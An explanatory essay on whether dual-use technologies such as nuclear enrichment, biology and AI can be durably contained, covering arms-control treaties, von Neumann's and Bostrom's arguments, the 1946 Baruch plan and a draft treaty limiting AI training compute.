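# Whether durable solutions exist for containing dual-use technologies

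## What containing a dual-use technology means

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or equipment serve both beneficial and destructive purposes. Examples include nuclear engineering, industrial chemistry, DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence. Banning such a technology means losing its benefits too, so since 1945 governments have mostly attempted the harder task of allowing beneficial uses while preventing destructive ones. Some attempts have lasted for decades, while others failed within a few years. People still disagree about whether any arrangement could contain these dangers permanently or whether each will eventually need replacing.

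Uranium enrichment shows the difficulty. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 93%. To raise the proportion, engineers feed a uranium gas through centrifuges, whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. Each centrifuge raises the proportion only slightly, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the two kinds of plant differ in how operators connect them.

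Most of the work of enriching uranium to the 93% used in bombs is done by the time it reaches the 5% used in reactor fuel. The physicist John Holdren works through the arithmetic in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and making a kilogram of 93% uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 of them. Making it from reactor fuel requires 19.7 kilograms of 5% uranium. Producing that fuel takes 143.6 units, at 7.29 per kilogram, which is 71% of the total and leaves only 58. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and most of that is gone by the reactor-fuel stage, when 232 kilograms of natural uranium have become about 20. On Holdren's figures, the roughly 2,900 modern centrifuges that keep one large reactor in fuel could enrich enough uranium in a year for about 15 bombs of the simple "gun" design,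 or about 30 of the more efficient implosion design.

Running the centrifuges also costs little. The electricity for one gun-type bomb would cost between $100,000 and $150,000 at American industrial prices. But a would-be bomb-maker cannot easily get the centrifuges, or uranium that somebody else has already enriched. Each is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that a user of the technology cannot do without. Much of arms control consists of finding chokepoints and monitoring them.

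### The basic terms

"Dual-use" has more than one meaning, and which one is used affects which controls seem sensible. The older sense contrasts civil with military uses. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, cite as typical the European Commission's definition, which covers items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". A newer sense contrasts benign with malign uses. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates it to the period after 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created an orthopoxvirus (the group that includes smallpox) that was 100% lethal in mice. Export controls suit the older sense because customs officers can stop physical goods. They are much less effective against published methods, and reports from the US National Academies in 2004 and 2017 rejected them as a way of controlling dual-use research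 in the life sciences. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the 2004 report helped shift concern from equipment to research itself.

That move made the definition harder to apply. A US government advisory board counts life-science research as "of concern" if one can reasonably anticipate that its results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes the board but concedes that it is hard to know what a malicious stranger would do with a given finding. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to predict other people's intentions. Artificial intelligence is dual-use in both senses. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, have both civilian and military uses, and both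 beneficial and harmful ones.

Containment means keeping the spread and harmful use of a technology within limits that a society accepts. (In AI safety the word can also mean confining a system to a test environment, which is a separate subject.) Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also requires the ability to close a technology down altogether at any stage of its development, in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* By that standard hardly any dual-use technology looks contained. The more modest standard leaves room for judgement, because the limits a society accepts may be well above zero. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in January 2025 they held 12,241 warheads, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of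 negotiations* (2026). Somebody who calls nuclear weapons "contained" means that nine states have them rather than thirty, and that none of the nine has used one in war since 1945.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. Which of these matters most depends on the technology. Nuclear weapons have so far involved governments, but Harris and colleagues note that biology and computing also involve private firms and even individuals. A biological or computer attack by such actors is also hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

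Verification means checking whether a party keeps to a limit, through inspection, monitoring or intelligence. A durable solution is a measure or institution that keeps working for generations, through technical and political change, without a redesign. An excellent rule that works for ten years may still fall short of this standard.

### The main treaties and bodies

Five names recur in any discussion of the subject:

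- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while promoting peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament; 191 states have joined it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, runs the treaty's "safeguards", the accounting and inspection of nuclear material; it can report a violation to the UN Security Council but, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out, it has no power to act on one itself.
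- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has no formal process of inspection; SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts its membership at 190 states.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, obliges its members to declare relevant facilities, and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).
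- The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods for export control, though each government decides for itself what to sell, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page makes plain.

### Three possible answers

A society that wants nuclear reactors without nuclear bombs might hope to solve the problem permanently with a single measure, such as a ban that everyone obeys or a technical fix that makes the civilian version useless to a weapon-maker. Either would work only if no later invention opened a new route to the weapon. Harris and colleagues conclude that no single approach to governance can deal with the risks of nuclear, biological and information technology alike. If they are right, no remedy will work for all three, although a separate remedy for each might still exist.

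A more modest hope is for a permanent institution that manages the problem rather than ending it. The institution would have inspectors, a budget and the authority to update its rules as the technology changes. It would have to survive new technology and new governments, including governments that want to get rid of it.

The remaining possibility is an endless series of narrower measures, each of which works for a time before someone has to renew, revise or replace it. The mathematician John von Neumann took roughly this view in a 1955 essay. On this view, people should ask how long each measure will last and whether a replacement will be ready, rather than which measure will be the final one.

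The line between a lasting institution and a series of measures is less sharp than it looks, since any competent institution revises its rules. The end of CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls, shows where the line falls. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it because a system built around the East-West divide no longer fitted the world, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The members kept using its control lists at home until they could set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding members included Russia, from the other side of the old divide. CoCom was not a durable solution on the definition above, because its membership, purpose and procedures all had to be redesigned, although some of its narrower measures carried on and one could call this a single system that changed its name.

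### What would count as success

Containment can succeed in three ways that are easy to confuse, and none of them implies the others. A control may last, a good outcome may last, or a control may produce a worthwhile delay.

A control's legal survival is only weak evidence that it is working well. The parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it remains in force even though three consecutive review conferences (2015, 2022 and 2026) ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest failure to deadlock over Iran. Experts cited by Geo News think the treaty continues with less legitimacy than before.

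The long absence of nuclear war is a good outcome that has lasted, but it is weak evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) works. Nobody used nuclear weapons between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 and the treaty's entry into force in 1970 either. People often credit the treaty anyway. UN Geneva (2026), for example, follows its praise of the NPT with the observation that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a conflict in the last 54 years. Harris and colleagues attribute a major part of this to deterrence, defence and the threat of reprisal. The proper test of the treaty is its effect on the number of states with the bomb, and judging that effect requires knowing how many would have wanted the bomb anyway.

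The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a case where containment should be measured by delay. Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive IAEA inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran kept to the terms for a while, then began to abandon them as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 it held an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by Holdren's figures represents 97% of the work needed to reach 93%. The deal plainly failed as a permanent settlement, but whether it was worth having depends on how much material Iran would have made in those years without it, what the other parties did with the time, and what they gave up in return.

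### How controls fail

Some controls collapse, as happened with New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. A collapse like this is at least public, so other governments can respond to it.

Evasion is worse in that respect, because the control appears to be working. Wasil and colleagues describe two examples. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the BWC until defectors exposed the programme. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme until an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed it in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found Iran in violation of its obligations. In both cases, people with their own reasons to talk raised the first public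 alarm, not inspectors, and the BWC had no inspectorate. Any list of known evasions is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out those that nobody revealed.

A control can also fail while everybody obeys it, because the technology changes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives the example of high-precision manufacturing, whose tools have become ordinary commercial products over two decades. A well-funded terrorist group could now afford a complete computer-controlled workshop. An export rule that relied on the scarcity of such tools would lose much of its force. SIPRI has a similar concern about biology, where AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are putting new demands on rules mostly written for older technology. In August 2026, the BWC's members were still negotiating over verification and a mechanism to keep up with new science. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing.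 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Arguments from principle can help determine whether a permanent solution is possible. They can show what it would require, such as an end to relevant invention or an authority that no state could leave, which makes it possible to consider how likely those conditions are. They don't provide a basis for predicting how many years a particular treaty will last.

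Case histories are needed to show how actual controls held up and why they failed. But there are few cases, and each happened only once. Nobody can rerun the years since 1970 without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have nuclear weapons.

Comparisons across technologies partly make up for this. They can suggest which features affect how easy a technology is to control, such as how readily an inspector can tell military use from civilian use, or how widely armies and industries have already adopted it. But the examples are few and differ in many ways, so the comparisons support rules of thumb better than general laws.

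Tests of inspection and screening measure only what a given method catches when somebody tries to evade it. A good result shows that a check is technically feasible, but not whether a government will accept it. For example, Russia cited Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for suspending New START, and better instruments would not have addressed that complaint.

Current controls, such as those on AI chips and models, show what governments and companies can enforce today, what enforcement costs, and what gets past it. Most of these controls are too new to show much about durability. Proposals for layered or adaptive control have even less of a record, so the fairest test is probably whether they would have coped with past failures: a country leaving a treaty, inspectors missing a secret programme, and scarce equipment becoming cheap.

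## Arguments that no permanent solution exists

John von Neumann made the best-known argument from principle against a permanent solution in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for Fortune magazine. He argued that nobody could make technology safe by banning its dangerous parts, and that people would have to manage the dangers one decision at a time. Von Neumann had advised the American armed forces since 1940, had created a computer that played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb, and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme.

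### Von Neumann's case against a ban

Von Neumann thought industrial societies had coped with the strains of new technology by spreading into new territory and forming larger political units. Faster machines mostly let people do bigger things in the same time, because human reactions and habits still set the pace. Each advance therefore enlarged the area that one operation could affect, and by the 1950s that area was approaching the whole earth. With no room left to expand into, societies could no longer absorb the strain this way.

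Von Neumann called forbidding dangerous technologies while keeping the rest a "pseudosolution". His first reason was that useful and harmful techniques grow out of the same knowledge. In one of his examples, a microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field could melt the ice and change the local climate, at a cost he compared to that of building a railway system. Anyone who understood the atmosphere well enough to do this helpfully could also use climate control as a weapon. He argued that in everyday practice, the useful and the harmful lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". In the long run, he thought, the sciences depend on each other so heavily that permanently suppressing one branch would mean ending technological progress.

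He cited the record of military secrecy as evidence. Officials who try to separate classified science from open science succeed for perhaps five years, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. He granted that gaining even a few years can matter for a military secret. A ban on a dangerous technology, however, has to hold indefinitely.

He gave no data for his half-decade estimate, but some later insiders were more pessimistic. In 1970 a task force on secrecy, which advised the US Defense Department under the physicist Frederick Seitz, thought classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that one year was a more reasonable assumption. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the group also believed that the government could usefully cut the volume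 of classified technical information by perhaps 90%. It suspected that the country would gain more than it lost from complete openness, but did not consider this practical.

A ban would also have to bind every country, because if a harmless technique is a short step from a military one, a country that cheats gains an advantage over one that complies. Von Neumann concluded that a ban would need worldwide enforcement. He thought this made the proposal circular, because states willing to obey such a powerful authority would already have settled the quarrels that made the technology dangerous.

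He thought the most important reason was cultural. Industrial civilisation is committed to invention, and he could imagine people giving that up only after the disasters that a ban was supposed to prevent. Even the Second World War had not disillusioned them enough, since industrial life had recovered strongly afterwards, perhaps most of all in the places that suffered worst.

John von Neumann thought that abolishing war would be a much better solution than prohibiting technology, but he doubted that the desire for peace would last. The revulsion against war that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. The practical reasons to avoid war were now stronger than ever, but people had believed that before and fought anyway. He saw no remaining safeguard except "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day to day or perhaps year to year.

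### What von Neumann left open

Von Neumann expected that people would need new political forms and procedures, and he thought humanity had a knack for coming through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble". His argument was therefore neither despairing nor a case against controls in general. He also warned that most first guesses about how a technology will change politics turn out to be wrong. He himself suggested that energy might be free within a few decades and that states would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale, and neither has happened.

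Von Neumann's essay makes a much stronger case against a permanent ban than against a permanent institution that licenses, inspects and revises its rules. He argues that without a ban, only a series of small, improvised decisions is left, but his reasons do not exclude such an institution. His point about enforcement limits how much power it could have, but governments might still obey a weaker body most of the time. Experienced inspectors may well get more of the small decisions right than a succession of ministers would.

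### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a broader reason to doubt that anybody can hold a technology back forever. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*).

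One argument is that neglecting a dangerous line of research does not prevent discovery for long. Even if every government refuses to fund it, scientists in other fields go on improving instruments and understanding for unrelated reasons. Eventually somebody reaches the capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A ban can therefore become ineffective before anybody has broken it. Precision machine tools show how this could happen, since ordinary manufacturers made them common for purposes unrelated to weapons.

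Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be wrong. It would be false if some physically possible technology were so difficult that even endless effort never produced it, or if people could develop some important capability but never did, although research in general continued. He also allows that research might stop, in which case the conjecture would not apply.

The entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, extends Bostrom's claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single trivial device that nobody ever bothered to build would refute this broader version. Bostrom's restriction to "important basic capabilities" makes the claim more believable but also harder to test, because somebody has to decide which capabilities qualify.

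Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves most of the containment problem open. It gives no timeline, so a delay of two centuries would be consistent with it. It also covers only whether anyone ever obtains a capability, while containment is mostly about how many others obtain it later and what they do with it. A state first obtained nuclear weapons in 1945, as the conjecture would predict, but the conjecture does not predict whether nine states or ninety would have them eighty years later. The falling cost of neglected routes would presumably help latecomers as well as pioneers, however. Bostrom himself notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

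He also thinks that the outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. This suggests developing protective technologies early, such as a vaccine before the disease spreads. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, considers the idea important but doubts how often it can work. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that somebody must first find two feasible technical paths. Businesses would pay well for that knowledge, so it is unlikely to be easy to find. The same person must then foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions it enables. Policy scholars call a version of this difficulty the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer before anybody understands its effects.

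### How closely the useful and the harmful are joined

Von Neumann treated the closeness of useful and harmful techniques as a general fact about technology, but it varies a great deal. Uranium enrichment allows a rough measurement. On Holdren's figures, ordinary reactor fuel has already had 71% of the work that bomb-grade uranium needs. Some reactors run on natural uranium instead, and their fuel would leave a bomb-maker all of the work still to do. (Such reactors also produce plutonium, another bomb material, so von Neumann would have had an answer.)

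How closely civilian and military uses are linked also depends on the stage at which somebody tries to separate them. The physics of enrichment is the same for everybody. A centrifuge can serve either purpose, but governments can count centrifuges and restrict their sale. A finished warhead has no ordinary civilian use. Von Neumann's premise is most convincing for knowledge, which is also what his half-decade estimate was about. A chokepoint in materials or machines might last much longer than a secret, which may be why the nuclear record looks at first like a counterexample to his argument.

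Some technologies have no late stage of development at which military and civilian uses separate. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) distinguishes relatively narrow developments, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, whose military effects it considers arguably more profound. Von Neumann's premise fits electricity much better than nuclear warheads. A government can forbid nuclear warheads and keep its nuclear power stations, but to deny an enemy the military benefits of electricity, it would have to interfere with practically every factory and railway the enemy owned.

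These differences also affect his argument about enforcement, because an authority needs more power the more it has to watch. Monitoring a few dozen large enrichment plants requires some intrusion, but monitoring every biology laboratory or computer in the world would require the kind of authority he thought could exist only after the underlying conflicts had ended.

### From "not yet" to "never"

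The fact that no control on a modern weapon has proved permanent does not show that none can be. Nuclear weapons have existed for little more than eighty years, so no control on them could have proved permanent yet. A control could also last for generations without being permanent.

A control with a 1% chance of failing every year would have a 37% chance of surviving for a century and almost no chance of surviving for a thousand years. It would not be permanent, but it might well work for several generations, which is what a durable solution has to do. If half of all secrets leaked within five years, at a steady rate, only about one in a million would stay secret for a century. The argument that every control fails eventually applies equally to both cases, even though they differ greatly in practice.

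The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived from 1970 to 2026, but that record is hard to interpret. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have had about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be fairly fragile and have survived partly by luck.

The risk that containment fails changes from year to year. An institution may become harder to abolish as officials and industries come to depend on it, or it may weaken as the technology outgrows its rules. Von Neumann expected technology to outgrow the rules because he thought technical progress would keep accelerating. His argument is stronger than one that only counts past failures, because he identified causes of continued failure in shared knowledge and the rewards for cheating. A rebuttal would need to show that those causes are weak in a particular case, or that an institution can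 adapt fast enough to keep up with them.

### Whether societies choose their technologies

Many historians and social scientists would object to this style of argument as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along. Several well-known twentieth-century writers came close to this view. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" as a force that people merely served, and Jacques Ellul thought that people made choices only under pressure from what was technically effective.

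A later generation of scholars, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found no such force. In Dafoe's summary, they found people with competing interests and ideas, who often did not know what the finished product would be. The bicycle could have looked different, and inventors pursued many designs that led nowhere. Scholars came to use "determinism" as a criticism of other people's work. On this view, saying that a technology "could not be stopped" leaves out the people who decided not to stop it.

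The objection to determinism is also political. Dotson (2015) treats determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised and examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. This belief can be partly self-fulfilling, because people rarely organise against something they consider inevitable. This challenges von Neumann's cultural premise that the attachment to invention is close to a fixed feature of industrial civilisation. A constructivist would see that attachment as an attitude people learned and could perhaps unlearn.

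Dafoe accepts much of this but thinks the constructivists looked too closely to see the larger pattern. He published a paper on the subject, *On Technological Determinism*, in 2015, and explained his position in the interview with an analogy. Scientists who study wind and falling rocks can explain the ripples on a stretch of water, but they will miss the tides if they dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises and falls with the Moon. In the same way, a historian who studies one invention sees people making choices but can miss the trends that nobody chose, which become visible over several centuries.

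Dafoe attributes those trends largely to military and economic competition. A society may ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the society must eventually follow or lose resources to the rival. In his phrase, technology "merely opens the door", and competition forces people through it. This account implies that one country's freedom to abstain depends on what other countries do, without assuming that technology has a will of its own.

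Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 200 to 250 years. Japan had firearms at the start of the period, but by his account the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country eventually lost the skill. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up firearms. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return the next year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which Japan's new rulers set out to learn all they could about Western industry.

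If Dafoe's account is even roughly right, Japan's government suppressed a major military technology for about two centuries, which easily meets the standard of lasting for generations. But Japan was an island under a single authority, and the arrangement lasted only while better-armed outsiders left it alone. When they stopped doing so, Japan could not resist them. A modern government considering giving up a useful weapon on its own has good reason to fear the same outcome, which supports von Neumann's claim that a ban must be worldwide.

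Competitive pressure varies between technologies, however. Rivals have little reason to copy a weapon with little military value. States that already have a powerful weapon also benefit from keeping it from others, so their rivalry can favour containment. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He also admits a methodological problem. Leaders act on imagined threats as well as real ones, so a critic can always attribute their behaviour to an ideology of national greatness instead of real competitive pressure.

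*Technological Change and the International System* brings together more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009. The rate of adoption rises and falls in waves, even after adjusting for differences between countries and between technologies. Waves on that scale are hard to explain by local choices alone, but this does not establish that military rivalry caused them.

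### Which premises evidence can test

Most of these claims are about how the world works, so evidence can count for or against them. The table gives the kind of finding that would weaken each one.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and harmful techniques are too close to separate | Empirical, and a matter of degree | Inspectors who can reliably tell them apart, or a scarce material that mainly weapon-makers need |
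| Secrecy lasts about half a decade | Empirical | Weapon designs or methods that rivals failed to learn for decades |
| A ban needs an overwhelmingly strong world authority | Partly empirical, partly a matter of definition | A ban that rival states obey although nobody can compel them |
| Industrial societies will not give up a line of invention | Empirical, about attitudes | Scientists or governments who abandoned a promising technology and did not return to it |
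| People eventually obtain every important basic capability | Empirical in form, but without a deadline | Little that anyone could observe, since "not yet" is always a possible reply |
| Competition forces reluctant societies to adopt | Empirical | Rivals who all left a militarily valuable technology alone for a long time |

Von Neumann's premise about world authority can easily become true by definition. Whenever an international body succeeded, a defender of the premise could reply that its members must already have settled their differences. A fair test would look for states that accepted limits on a particular weapon while remaining hostile in other respects. If such cases exist, governments can sometimes control a dangerous technology without first resolving the conflicts that make it dangerous.

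## Arguments for a lasting world authority

The first argument for a permanent authority is that small risks add up over time. If a civilisation faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it has a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century, just as a control with a 1% yearly chance of failure has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years is about one in 23,000.

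Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what anything, from a computer file to a civilisation, would need in order to last for ever. If the yearly risk of destruction stays constant, however small, the chance of survival eventually shrinks towards zero, but a falling risk can prevent this. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% of itself each year, it is 0.95% in the second year and about 0.90% in the third. Added together over all future years, these risks come to 20%, the same total as twenty years at 1%. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore about 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

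This standard is hard to meet with continuing measures. The risk in the example halves every 13 or 14 years, falling to about 0.006% a year after a century. A government that replaces each worn-out control with an equally good one only holds the risk constant, which is not enough. However, requiring safety "for ever" is a severe test. If the improvement stopped after 45 years, when the risk had reached 0.1% a year, a catastrophe would still come eventually, but people would have about a 90% chance of getting through any given century without one.

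Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a ban on new technology froze the world at a risky stage of development, the world would keep facing that stage's risk. They expect growth to help, because a richer society will give up more consumption for safety, but they acknowledge that people who call the present danger temporary have rarely defended the claim well. Their model also assumes that a single planner decides how much civilisation spends on safety. No such planner exists, and the case for a world authority is largely a case for creating one.

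### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

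His main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real bombs need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imagined world, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments, but the reason would leak out, or scientists abroad would rediscover the method. It could ban glass, but old panes would still be everywhere. In any large population a few people would want to destroy a city, and each could act alone.

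Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

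He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
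| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

Bostrom argues for policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little against a Type 1 technology, one that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need hundreds of such users or just one. Secrecy fails once somebody rediscovers the idea.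 Restricting materials works for uranium, but it would not work if a weapon could be made from something as common as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

The remaining option is to intercept almost anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need an institution able to enforce agreements between them, because policing at home would not restrain the states themselves. A biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions would require both domestic policing and international enforcement, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger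 all the others.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If true, it is one reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and that reason is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not say whether they would be desirable overall. The governance he has in mind is only a narrow capacity to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, which need not amount to a general world government.

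Like his completion conjecture, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has no deadline, so it is hard to test. Every invention so far has either depended on something scarce or done too little damage to destroy civilisation, and that record fits the hypothesis as well as the opposite view. The hypothesis also allows for more limited measures where a chokepoint exists. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for laboratories, which would then not need their own machines. A vulnerability can also end if somebody invents a good enough defence, in which case the authority would not have to be permanent.

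### The attempt of 1946

Governments came closest to creating such an authority just after the Second World War. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US Secretary of State appointed a committee to prepare an American position. Its leading members were Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the plan, which became the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946.

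*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the planners thought inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity with a military application. States would give up those activities but could run power stations on fuel from the authority. International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because if only the authority could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owners claimed it was for.

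The planners also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that its collapse would not leave one state with a decisive lead. Another part of the plan relied on experts' mistaken belief that they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that the Soviet Union could not block action against itself. His plan would also have returned mining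 and refining to private industry.

The first step in Baruch's plan was a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw with little to lose. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing that disarmament come first. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country's own laws would set the penalties for violations, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

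Baruch concentrated on the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle, because each side's proposal put the other at greater risk at the start.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *The Baruch Plan*, a later study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. By the middle of 1946, however, the American administration had already lost whatever hope it had, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as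 overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the unequal starting point. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), they concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everybody else.

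This is a single case, and the authority was never created, so it provides no evidence about how long one would last. The failure also fits von Neumann's view that states must settle their quarrels before they will obey a strong authority. Still, a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built made it official policy to give up that monopoly. Fear of the bomb, the experience of the war and the influence of the scientists briefly made this politically possible, and another shock could make it possible again.

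### A draft treaty on superintelligence

A recent proposal of the same kind concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than people at every mental task. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction.

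Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powers. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. Verifying compliance is a separate technical problem.

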